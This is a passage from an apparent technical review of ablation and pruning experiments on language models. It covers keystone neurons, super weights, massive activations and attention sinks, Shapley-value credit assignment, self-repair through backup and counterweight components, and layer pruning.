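Measuring only perplexity can hide the difference between removing keystone neurons and removing random ones. In a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, silencing 563 random neurons raised perplexity on web text from 69 to 501 but lowered the model's MMLU score only from 47.7% to 45.8%. Silencing its 563 keystone neurons raised perplexity about as much, to 521, but reduced the MMLU score to zero.

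Datta and colleagues describe a failure that looks more like a loss of reasoning. They asked Qwen3-4B how much each child gets if Greg and his three younger siblings share $20 equally. After one removal, the model repeated "Greg" over and over, but after another it wrote a fluent solution that divided the money among three children instead of four. A fluent but wrong answer is better evidence that a removal damaged reasoning, because the model can still write. However, a single example cannot show how often this happens, and intact models also make such mistakes.

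### What these removals show about necessity

When removing a set of components reliably breaks a model and removing random ones does not, the model needs that set to work normally. The evidence for this is good, especially for super experts and for the super weights that a second group tested. It is less certain what the model needs them for, because repeated words, rows of backslashes and missing final lines could all result from a fault in producing text.

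None of the searches proves that its set is the smallest possible. Qin and colleagues silenced every neuron down to a certain place in their ranking, so a set of 45 may include some that make no difference. In two small Llama models, they tested every combination of the four critical neurons and found that only removing all four caused a collapse, but a different set of three or fewer might also have caused one. The published numbers are therefore upper limits on the fewest components whose removal breaks a model.

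A model can depend on a small set of neurons and still need many of the others. Ji and colleagues removed neurons at random from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Removing about 1% of them lowered its MMLU score from 71.3% to 49.7% and its competition mathematics score from 49.6% to 13.0%. With about 3% removed, it solved none of the competition problems. Removing the 90 keystone neurons still does far more damage per neuron.

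## Telling an ability from the conditions it needs

If removing a few parameters or neurons breaks a language model, those components may have implemented its abilities, or the rest of the network may have needed them to function. Researchers have studied this most closely for massive activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found values of about 2,600 in the residual stream of Llama-2-7B, where the median was 0.2. Super weights help produce such values. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight in Llama-7B, the model's massive activation shrank by 75%.

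Tokens with massive activations usually also become attention sinks, meaning they receive far more attention than their content justifies. In Llama and other widely used models, the first token of a text often gets the most attention in 98% of attention heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

### How a massive activation forms and disappears

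A group led by Shangwen Sun later worked out where these values come from. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed them through several Llama and Qwen models and found the same sequence each time:

1. An early feed-forward block writes huge values into a few channels, but only for certain tokens.
2. The residual stream carries these values through the middle of the network. Later blocks add to the same channels, but by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller.
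3. Before each later block, normalization turns the token's vector into one that is nearly the same whatever the text.
4. Attention heads use this nearly constant vector as a fixed reference.
5. A late block adds values of the opposite sign, which cancel the huge values before the model makes its prediction.

Llama-2-7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. The fourth writes the values and the 62nd cancels them.

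The feed-forward blocks in these models multiply two projections of the incoming vector. In the affected channels, both projections respond to almost the same direction, so the output grows with the square of the match:

output in channel k ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

Here h is the incoming vector, s is the direction that triggers the channel, and λₖ sets how strongly channel k responds. A vector that matches s ten times as strongly produces an output 100 times as large. The affected channels share the same s, so they spike together in nearly fixed proportions.

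The first token almost always triggers massive activations. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention blocks transform it in the same way whatever follows, and this pushes it towards s. More than 98% of the tokens in each model's vocabulary produce a massive activation when they come first. Full stops and line breaks can also trigger them. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) independently explained both the sudden rise and the late fall from the layers' parameters.

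This also explains what at least one super weight does. The super weight that Yu and colleagues list for Llama-2-7B is in the feed-forward block that writes the massive activations. It feeds channel 2533, one of the two channels where Mingjie Sun and colleagues had found them.

### A worked example of normalization

Leaving out a learned scale, the normalization in these models is

RMSNorm(h) = √d × h / ‖h‖

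where d is the number of channels and ‖h‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Take two tokens in a network with four channels, two of which have massive activations. The length of token A's vector is almost exactly 500, and √4 is 2, so normalization multiplies each value by 2/500.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Before normalization | (400, −300, 1, 2) | (800, −600, 3, −1) |
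| After normalization | (1.6, −1.2, 0.004, 0.008) | (1.6, −1.2, 0.006, −0.002) |
| After normalization, with the large values zeroed first | (0, 0, 0.89, 1.79) | (0, 0, 1.90, −0.63) |

The tokens began with different values in every channel, but normalization makes them almost identical. Zeroing the two large values also makes the remaining values over 200 times larger, so the later layers receive a vector unlike any they received for such tokens in training. Much of the damage is therefore likely to be what Li and Janson call spoofing.

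The attention heads then lose their sink, a token that draws attention but usually contributes very little to a head's output. A head's attention shares must add up to 100% even when no token is relevant, and a sink can take most of that attention. Each token's share is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. If a sink scores 5 and three ordinary tokens score 0, the sink gets 98% of the attention and the other three share 2%, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If the sink's score falls to 0, the ordinary tokens' share rises to 75%, and the head adds about 38 times as much irrelevant material.

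### Replacing the value with a constant

If later layers need only a fixed reference, a typical constant should work as well as the original value. Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested this before anyone had worked out the full mechanism. Zeroing four massive activations in Llama-2-7B reduced its average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, below the roughly 40% expected from guessing. Setting them instead to their averages over 100 other texts kept accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did not lower accuracy.

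Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models. They used separate averages for the first token and for later tokens, because the values differ greatly in size. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
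| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26.2 million | 4.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

The averages worked in all six models. A value that can stay the same for every text carries almost no information about which text the model is reading, so its specificity on ordinary text is close to zero.

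In Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, even zeroing the massive activations did almost no harm, so a model can have massive activations without depending on them. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would break.

Weakening the constant vector may even help slightly. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked some of the attention-input channels that normalization amplifies most, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's scores on five tests rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points. We can't learn much from such small gains about how to build better models, but they would be surprising if the model did its reasoning in the constant vector.

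### Models trained without massive activations

Shangwen Sun and colleagues also trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. They counted an attention head as having a sink if one token received more than 30% of the head's attention on average.

| Design | Perplexity | Largest activation | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
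| Standard | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| The same, with input normalization only for attention scores | 10.0 | 92 | 42.0% |
| Each channel squashed separately instead of normalized | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |
| A gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 186 | 6.4% |

Mingjie Sun and colleagues defined a massive activation as one that exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. Some of the redesigned models still have values above 100, but their largest values are a small fraction of the size of those in the standard model, and all the models predict text about equally well.

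The gate uses the current token to calculate how much of a head's output to let through. With the gate, the model needs neither huge values nor many sinks, which suggests that it had been using sinks to reduce the output of heads. Sinks and massive activations can also change independently. Extra normalization removed most of the spike but kept the sinks, while training only on predictions late in long texts cut the share of heads with sinks to 13.0% and raised the largest activation to 38,470. Perplexity was also 10.1 in that model.

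Zeroing a few massive activations in Llama-2-7B makes its performance collapse, yet models trained without such values are not much worse at predicting text. This is strong evidence that a model's intelligence isn't necessarily located in the parts whose removal makes it fail.

Retraining alone can't rule out that a redesigned model learned to keep its intelligence somewhere else, much as a brain that grows up without a cerebellum may develop other ways of doing things. But in the original model, a constant works just as well as the real values, and a value that is the same for every question can't by itself make the model favour one answer to one question and a different answer to the next. Together, the two results make it much more likely that massive activations are an enabling condition.

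Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared these models only on text prediction, but released models provide some evidence beyond that. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found no prominent massive activations in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, or in Qwen3-Next. GPT-OSS has learned parameters that act as a sink, and Qwen3-Next has gates in its attention blocks. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 either.

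### Why models produce such large values

Qiu and colleagues think models use outliers, which are unusually large values, to rescale the other values. Normalization divides a whole vector by its length, so increasing one channel makes all the others smaller.

Part of the evidence comes from channels with large values at nearly every token, called residual sinks. In one model, the learned scale applied after normalization was close to 1 for most channels but as low as 0.004 for the residual sink. The sink's large value therefore affected the other channels through the division in normalization, and the small scale then removed most of that value.

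They also limited how large values could become during training, which failed when the limit was 100 or less. When they instead added a gate after normalization so that the model could rescale its vectors directly, a 24-billion-parameter model's average score across 11 tests rose from 52.7% to 54.8%. The comparison model already had gates in its attention blocks, so this result is mainly about residual sinks.

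The two groups disagree about whether a model can do without normalization. Shangwen Sun and colleagues squashed each channel separately without hurting performance, while Qiu and colleagues found that this raised loss by 0.259, or about 30% higher perplexity. Learning rates may explain some of the difference. Qiu and colleagues had to train the altered model at about a ninth of the standard model's rate to keep it stable, whereas Shangwen Sun and colleagues used a low rate for their standard model too. Normalization may matter more for fast, stable training than for what a model can eventually learn.

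Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose another function in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that massive activations keep a network's internal vectors away from the points where its neurons switch on or off, so that small disturbances change its output less. They tested a small language model trained on Shakespeare with disturbances designed to change its predictions. Zeroing the four largest activations reduced the share of predictions that survived from 59.4% to 2.0%, while zeroing four random activations reduced it only to 57.3%. But zeroing the largest four also reduced accuracy without any disturbance, from 63.5% to 26.0%, so the model's fragility may be a result of general damage. If they are right, massive activations still support the computation without determining its answers.

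### Evidence that constants are not enough

Two experiments suggest that some components whose removal breaks a model do more than supply a constant. In the first, Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B, then restored the massive activation at the layer where it normally appears. If the super weight mattered only because it produces this activation, the model should have recovered fully. Average accuracy rose from 35.1% to about 50%, which is only about 42% of the way back to the original 70.1%. Perplexity on web text was still 476, compared with 7.08 for the intact model.

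Even 42% may be too high. Two of the seven test scores returned to their original values to two decimal places, which is odd for a model that still predicted text so badly. Those two scores may be errors, and the recovery on the other five tests was about 31%.

The rest of the loss may come from other tokens. Yu and colleagues note that a super weight should affect the same channel at every token, but massive activations occur at only a few. Llama-2-7B has them at both the first token and the first full stop or line break. If Llama-7B does too, restoring a single value would leave some massive activations missing. A better test would restore the super weight's average contribution at every token. If the model still failed, the super weight would probably be passing on information that varies with the text.

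In the other experiment, Ji and colleagues replaced the outputs of keystone neurons with constants, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still scored zero on all four benchmarks. They tried constants taken from the model's responses to each of their four prompts and got the same result every time. They conclude that the model needs the exact values these neurons produce at each token.

Replacing a keystone neuron's output with a constant could remove a lot of information, even though they also found that these neurons vary little relative to their average output. A small relative variation can be large in absolute terms. If a neuron's output averages 100 and ranges from 95 to 105, it stays within 5% of its average, but its range is ten times that of a neuron whose output goes from 0 to 1.

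The constants may also have been unsuitable, because they came from the responses, while massive activations occur mostly at the first token of the whole text. If Ji and colleagues also used these constants while the model was reading the prompt, they may have removed the massive activation at the first token, much as zeroing would. They describe the replacement as happening "during generation", which leaves this unclear. Using a separate constant for the first token, as Owen and colleagues did, would avoid the problem.

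So keystone neurons probably carry information that changes from token to token, but the experiment doesn't show what that information is about. It could concern the content of the answer, or only how strongly the model should scale other signals at each point.

### Have the studies found the same components?

Super weights and massive activations seem to be parts of one mechanism. Super experts probably belong to it too, since researchers found them by searching the layers where massive activations form. The critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found may also be involved, since most are in the first and last few layers, close to where models create and cancel massive activations. Silencing a neuron that helps cancel them could leave a huge value in the residual stream just before the model makes its prediction.

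Keystone neurons seem to differ from massive activations. They occur throughout the network, in attention matrices as well as feed-forward ones. Ji and colleagues chose them by their average output over a response, which could easily miss a value that is huge only at the first token. Constants can replace massive activations, but they did not work as replacements for keystone neurons.

Super weights and keystone neurons may still overlap. Ji and colleagues count each row or column of a matrix as a neuron, and every super weight lies in one row and one column. Researchers could check whether those rows and columns are in a model's keystone set and, if so, replace them with constants separately from the other keystone neurons. If the model broke only when they replaced the others, the keystone set would contain both fixed references and neurons that carry changing information.

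### Three tests

A reader who hears that removing some component destroys a model's intelligence can ask whether anyone has tried the following tests.

If removing a component impairs the model, one test is to replace the component's output with a typical value from other texts, using a separate value for the first token. If the model recovers, the component was not supplying information about the particular question. If it doesn't recover, the constant may have been a poor choice, so the next step is to search for the best one, as in optimal ablation. If even the best constant fails, the model depends on variation in the component's output.

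Researchers can test whether a component carries content or is an enabling condition by scaling its output up and down, or by replacing that output with the one it produced for another question. If the answer moves towards the right answer to the other question, the component carries content. If performance on every task falls together, the component is more likely to be an enabling condition. When Ji and colleagues scaled the outputs of keystone neurons up or down, performance fell sharply, but they combined four benchmarks into one score, which could hide differences between abilities.

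Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, varied another fixed reference in more detail. The average of Phi-2's internal vectors points in a nearly constant direction on ordinary text, which keeps most of its feed-forward neurons below their activation threshold. Removing that direction at one layer made about nine times as many neurons strongly active and shifted the model's output probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.52. Removing half of it shifted them by only 0.04. Replacing the direction with a random one did almost as much damage as removing it, but replacing it with a very similar direction from another layer shifted the probabilities by only 0.004. The neurons seem to need this particular reference, which helps set how easily they become active.

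Another test is to train a model of the same size on the same data, but with a design that does not produce the component, and compare the two models on the abilities in question. If the new model does as well, the ability does not depend on that component. If it does worse, the component may still have been doing a supporting job that the new design left undone. For example, Qiu and colleagues could not train their standard model when they limited its activations to 10. After they added gates to its attention blocks, training succeeded with the same limit, and the loss was only 0.003 higher than without the limit.

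## Allowing for backups and joint effects

In the quiz system with interchangeable solvers, removing one solver made no difference, even though the solvers did all the answering. It is easier to work out each component's contribution in a smaller system with three components, A, B and C. This system succeeds and scores 1 if C and at least one of A and B work. Otherwise it fails and scores 0. Removing C from the intact system lowers the score from 1 to 0, while removing only A or only B leaves it at 1 because the other is still there. C therefore seems solely responsible for the success, yet it can't succeed by itself. The smallest sets that succeed are C with A and C with B.

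Mackie's definition of a cause fits A well, because A and C together are enough for success and A is an essential part of that pair, even though B and C would also have been enough. *Lost in translation* argues that each factor in a complex system has this kind of role, and that looking for single necessary or sufficient links suits only simple systems whose parts work in series.

### Dividing the credit

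The Shapley value, which averages over every order of switching the components on, gives A and B some of the credit. Three components have six orders:

| Order | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

C gets the credit whenever A or B comes before it. A gets it only when C comes first and B last. The general formula groups together the orders in which the same components come before component i:

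φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of components, S is any set of components that leaves out i, |S| is the number of components in S, and v(S) is the score with only S switched on. Adding A raises the score only when S contains just C, and that set has a weight of 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6.

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) lists three properties that make this division of credit fair: interchangeable components get equal credit, a component that never contributes gets none, and the credits add up to the full score. The effects of single removals need not add up to the full score.

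As with the reader in the quiz system, a large share of the credit doesn't show that C is more than an enabling condition.

### Estimating the values

A system with n components has 2ⁿ possible combinations of intact and knocked-out components. The system above has eight, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³, which is too many to test. *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* (2008) describes the same problem in genetics, where even knocking out genes in pairs takes on the order of n² experiments.

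Researchers therefore sample random orders and average the results. With 1,000 orders, the estimate for C would typically be within about 0.015 of 2/3. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, wanted only the neurons with the largest values, so they used a "multi-armed bandit" algorithm, which uses most of its samples on the neurons that still look promising. It found the top neurons orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

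### Results from brains and artificial networks

Keinan and colleagues first applied this approach to lesion data in 2004. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005) explains that each experiment damages a different set of elements, and the analysis treats the intact ones as a team of players and their performance as the team's winnings.

*Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (2016) applied the method to stroke patients, with the brain divided into 16 regions. These regions can be damaged in 65,536 combinations, and any group of patients will include only a small fraction of them, so researchers have to estimate the rest.

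In an artificial network, researchers can remove any combination of parts. Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved a network of 19 neurons to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people. They removed each neuron and connection one at a time, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. Removing neuron 0 alone hardly changed the score, but it had the highest Shapley value of any neuron.

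Cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. This is odd, because removing the whole neuron also removes that connection. Neuron 0 is the output for doing nothing. One input excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 overrode the other outputs, so the player did nothing. Cutting the exciting input as well restored the score. Neuroscientists call this pattern, in which a second lesion undoes the harm from a first, the Sprague effect, and they first described it in cats.

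Ghorbani and Zou removed the 30 filters (units that detect a particular pattern) with the highest Shapley values from Inception-v3, a much larger network that classifies images. This effectively destroyed its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. The result shows only that the network needs those filters. They also used Shapley values to find filters responsible for biased predictions in face recognition, and proposed removing such filters as a quick repair.

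### Averaging over badly damaged networks

Removing neuron 0 from the intact Space Invaders network did almost nothing, so nearly all of the neuron's credit must have come from networks that were already missing other neurons. When a network has many components, Shapley values always give little weight to the intact network, because they average a component's effect over random orders in which it is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between. For a head in GPT-2 small, the comparison with the otherwise intact model gets only 1/144 of the weight, and half of the weight goes to models that are missing more than half of their other heads.

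Models with components removed may behave in ways that tell us little about the intact model. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* warns that perturbing a brain may force it into an unnatural state. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a similar warning about ablation in language models. Li and Janson call the resulting harm spoofing. Both warnings apply to removing even one component, but averaging over all combinations of removed components makes the problem worse.

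When Ji and colleagues removed neurons at random from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it solved no competition mathematics problems once about 3% were gone. In a Shapley calculation for that score, which adds neurons in many different orders, the score would typically stay at zero until about 97% of the neurons were on, and the last 3% would get all the credit. The Shapley values might then mostly reflect how much damage of any kind the model can tolerate.

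Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. Damaged networks are the right cases to study if we want to know which parts could keep a system going after an injury. Averaging only over combinations with few components missing makes more sense for finding out which parts produce the system's answers in normal use.

### Self-repair in language models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair, in which later parts of a language model partly make up for the loss of an earlier one. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model prompts that required factual knowledge and measured each layer's effect on the logit of the model's top answer, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

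"The Hydra Effect" measured a layer's effect in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit. The total effect is how far the logit falls when that output is replaced with one from another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which is surprising because later layers that depend on the missing output could fail too. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. This compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

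Only part of this came from other attention layers taking over. Some feed-forward blocks normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when the attention layer was no longer raising it. A backup and a reduced brake look alike when we remove one component, but they deserve different credit. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which component P adds 1 to a logit and a later component N reacts by subtracting 0.7. Removing P lowers the logit by only 0.3, as if a backup had replaced 70% of its work. But N does nothing without P, so the Shapley values are

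P: (1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.65
N: (−0.7 + 0) / 2 = −0.35

N's credit is negative, whereas a real backup such as B gets positive credit.

Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads from several language models as the models processed ordinary text. Later layers often compensated for the loss, but usually only in part. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and it sometimes exceeded the loss, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

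### Repair that comes from normalization

Some self-repair happens without any other component changing its output, because the model normalizes the residual stream before it calculates its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so after normalization everything left in it counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

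S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 10, of which a head supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes the divisor 2% smaller, so that S/S′ is about 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has compensated for the loss of the head. This rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can't change which answer ranks first.

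Rushing and Nanda found apparent repair even for heads in a model's last layer, where no later component could have compensated. They roughly estimate that normalization accounts for up to 30% of self-repair. The result also depends on the value that replaces a head's output. For one head in a small model, S exceeded S′ on every token they examined when they set the head's output to zero, and on 91% of tokens when they resampled it.

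Later studies of particular tasks suggest a smaller role for normalization. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL that help it retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence. The rest of the network compensated for 0.97 logits of the loss. Other heads and feed-forward blocks supplied 0.51 of this, and another 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the answer and now suppressed it less. Normalization accounted for the remaining 0.14 or so.

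### Backups and counterweights

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. Three heads normally copy the correct name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. The direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance when normalization was held fixed, so rescaling explains little of the increase.

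Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components separately in an intact model can't always distinguish an inactive backup from a useless component. For example, we could add a useless component D to the system of A, B and C. Removing either B or D from the intact system doesn't change the score. Once A is gone, removing B lowers the score by 1 point, while removing D still has no effect. Gong and colleagues' method ranks heads by how much the effect of removing them grows once other components are gone. It placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. The tester still has to decide which components to remove first.

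Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on during self-repair. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then varied the strength λ of those neurons' signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). Within that range, most of the later components they tested followed a straight line:

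contribution = own + γλ

If own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5, the component contributes −0.3 normally and 0.2 when the signal is gone. In an ablation, this change would look like a helpful response of 0.5, but the component follows the same rule in both cases. Of the 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those had a negative γ. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at half strength with a typical error of 9% of a component's range.

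They also tested GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the rule, all with a negative γ, and they conclude that the reported backups are counterweights. But a negative γ means only that a component adds more as the signal weakens. The backups that Gong and colleagues measured were already helping the right answer before the removal, so their larger contribution afterward can't come from ceasing to oppose it. A backup can also follow a fixed rule, as B does in the worked example.

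Ordinary interactions between layers may explain some self-repair. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote, even in an undamaged model. When they removed the previous layer's output from the next layer's input, the cancellation weakened, and in some cases the next layer added back some of what was missing. They warn that removing the whole output puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use.

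### Less compensation in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They removed retrieval heads until the lost direct contribution was 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, compensation was 0.55 logits, so the right name's lead was slightly larger than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost.

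One reason is that the smallest model had more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2 in the largest model. The largest model still had useful backups. In a similar test with a loss of 0.85 logits, the lead fell by 0.58 when the other heads could respond and by 0.88 when the researchers held selected backups at their normal outputs.

Removing heads may therefore understate their contribution more in a small model than in a large one. Larger models are also not automatically better at working around damage, although the evidence comes from one kind of sentence. The pattern was similar when Gupta and colleagues stored the heads' parameters less precisely instead of removing the heads. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest.

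### A collapse at the third neuron

Backups can also make damage look sudden. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for the capital of France while silencing its three critical neurons, which they had ranked by sensitivity to noise. With one neuron silenced, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.738. With two silenced, the probability fell to 0.457, but "Paris" was still the top answer. With all three silenced, it fell to 0.000005, and 30,697 other tokens ranked higher.

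How sharp this threshold looks depends on the scale. Silencing the second neuron lowered the probability by 0.28, and silencing the third lowered it by 0.46, which is less than twice as much. On a logarithmic scale, like the one used to compute perplexity, the third drop was about 24 times as large as the second. If we counted only whether the top answer was right, silencing the second neuron would have no effect.

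The collapse came when the third neuron was silenced, but that doesn't justify giving it most of the credit, since another neuron might have come last in a different order. Qin and colleagues did not report the other orders for this model, but they tested every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, which collapsed only when they silenced all four. Its perplexity rose from 17.9 to at most 18.5 with one neuron silenced, to between 22.7 and 24.9 with any three silenced, and to 1.59 million with all four silenced.

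These figures are enough to calculate exact Shapley values for the four neurons. With the logarithm of perplexity as the score, each neuron gets between 24.8% and 25.2% of the credit for preventing the collapse. The four single effects add up to less than 1% of the joint effect.

Equal credit can hide very different arrangements. Suppose a system has three identical components and works as long as enough of them remain:

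| Number that must remain | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing two | Loss from removing three | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Any one component can do the job alone in the first system, while the third system needs all of them. The Shapley values are the same because the components within each system are interchangeable. The critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B resemble the first system, since any one of the four is enough to keep perplexity fairly low when the rest of the model is intact. We can see this only by removing them in pairs, in threes and all together.

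## Keeping only a fraction and seeing what survives

Silencing three neurons can ruin a language model, but nobody would expect those three neurons to answer questions on their own. Researchers test whether a small part is sufficient for an ability by removing everything else and checking whether the ability survives. Engineers have run versions of this experiment for decades because smaller networks need less computation.

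### Pruning

Pruning means permanently deleting parts of a trained network. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the parameters closest to zero, on the assumption that a small parameter has a small effect. This leaves gaps scattered irregularly through the network. Thennal D K, Fischer and Biemann (2024) point out in *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* that ordinary hardware gains little from such gaps. Many engineers therefore remove whole attention heads or layers instead.

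Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin used magnitude pruning for a different purpose in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained small image classifiers, deleted the smallest parameters, reset the remaining ones to their starting values and trained them again. The pruned networks were often less than a fifth of the original size, yet they matched the accuracy of the full ones. When the remaining parameters started from new random values, the networks learned more slowly and did worse. Frankle and Carbin concluded that a large network contains "winning tickets", small sets of connections whose starting values happen to train well. A small part of the network was enough to learn the task, but they could find it only by training the whole network first. This fits the suggestion that large networks learn better because they have more ways to find a good solution.

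Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh's *SparseGPT* (2023) deleted at least half of the individual parameters of some very large language models without retraining, and perplexity hardly rose. Removing whole layers does more harm. *Shortened LLaMA* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of removing layers from Vicuna-7B, a chat model. The intact model had a perplexity of 17.1 and an average accuracy of 65.9% on seven tests of common sense and science, where guessing would score about 36%.

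| Parameters removed | No retraining | Light retraining | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.1; 55.6% | 18.8; 60.7% | 14.3; 61.5% |
| 45% | 110.4; 40.2% | 37.0; 47.0% | 16.0; 57.1% |
| 60% | 731.5; 39.1% | 68.9; 40.1% | 17.1; 55.0% |
| 80% | 18,731; 37.4% | 1,002; 37.1% | 20.5; 49.2% |

Each cell gives perplexity, then accuracy. The first column of results uses another group's method for choosing layers, so it is not exactly comparable with the other two. Light retraining used 50,000 examples and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Continued pretraining updated every parameter on a large collection of text and took up to two weeks on eight powerful processors.

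Without retraining, the model had lost most of its advantage over guessing by the time 45% of its parameters were removed. Continued pretraining restored much of its performance, but the more researchers retrain a pruned model, the less we can learn from its score about what the surviving layers could already do. Those layers still held something useful, since Kim and colleagues report that they learned faster and reached better results than the same small network trained from random values.

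Size was a poor guide to which layers to remove. The earliest layers ranked as unimportant by size, but removing them did severe damage, so Kim and colleagues kept the first four and the last two.

Which layers a model needs also depends on its task. Thennal D K and colleagues converted four language models into text encoders, which turn a passage into a single vector for uses such as search. They removed layers from the end and then trained what was left for 1,000 steps. Removing up to 30% of the layers made almost no difference, and removing 80% lowered their best model's score only from 64.9 to 59.8. They also describe earlier work in which models with up to half of their layers removed still answered questions well after a little retraining, as long as they kept the final layer, which the text encoders did not need.

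### Layer pruning and long reasoning

Most of these results come from tests in which a model picks an answer or produces a vector. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, also tested what pruned models could write. They removed about a quarter of the layers from four models with roughly 2 billion to 8 billion parameters. In one version of the experiment, they chose the layers whose outputs were most similar to their inputs, then retrained each pruned model on the intact model's own answers to about 90,000 prompts. The models retained these shares of their original scores:

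| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval+) | Programming (MBPP+) | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 86% | 26% | 39% | 30% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 33% | 28% | 40% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 40% | 51% | 72% | 7% |

Llama kept about 84% of its above-chance score on the multiple-choice tasks, and Qwen kept about 63%. Qwen's accuracy on MMLU fell from about 74% to 40%. Even so, both models lost more on the written tasks, where Llama retained 63% on average and Qwen 47%.

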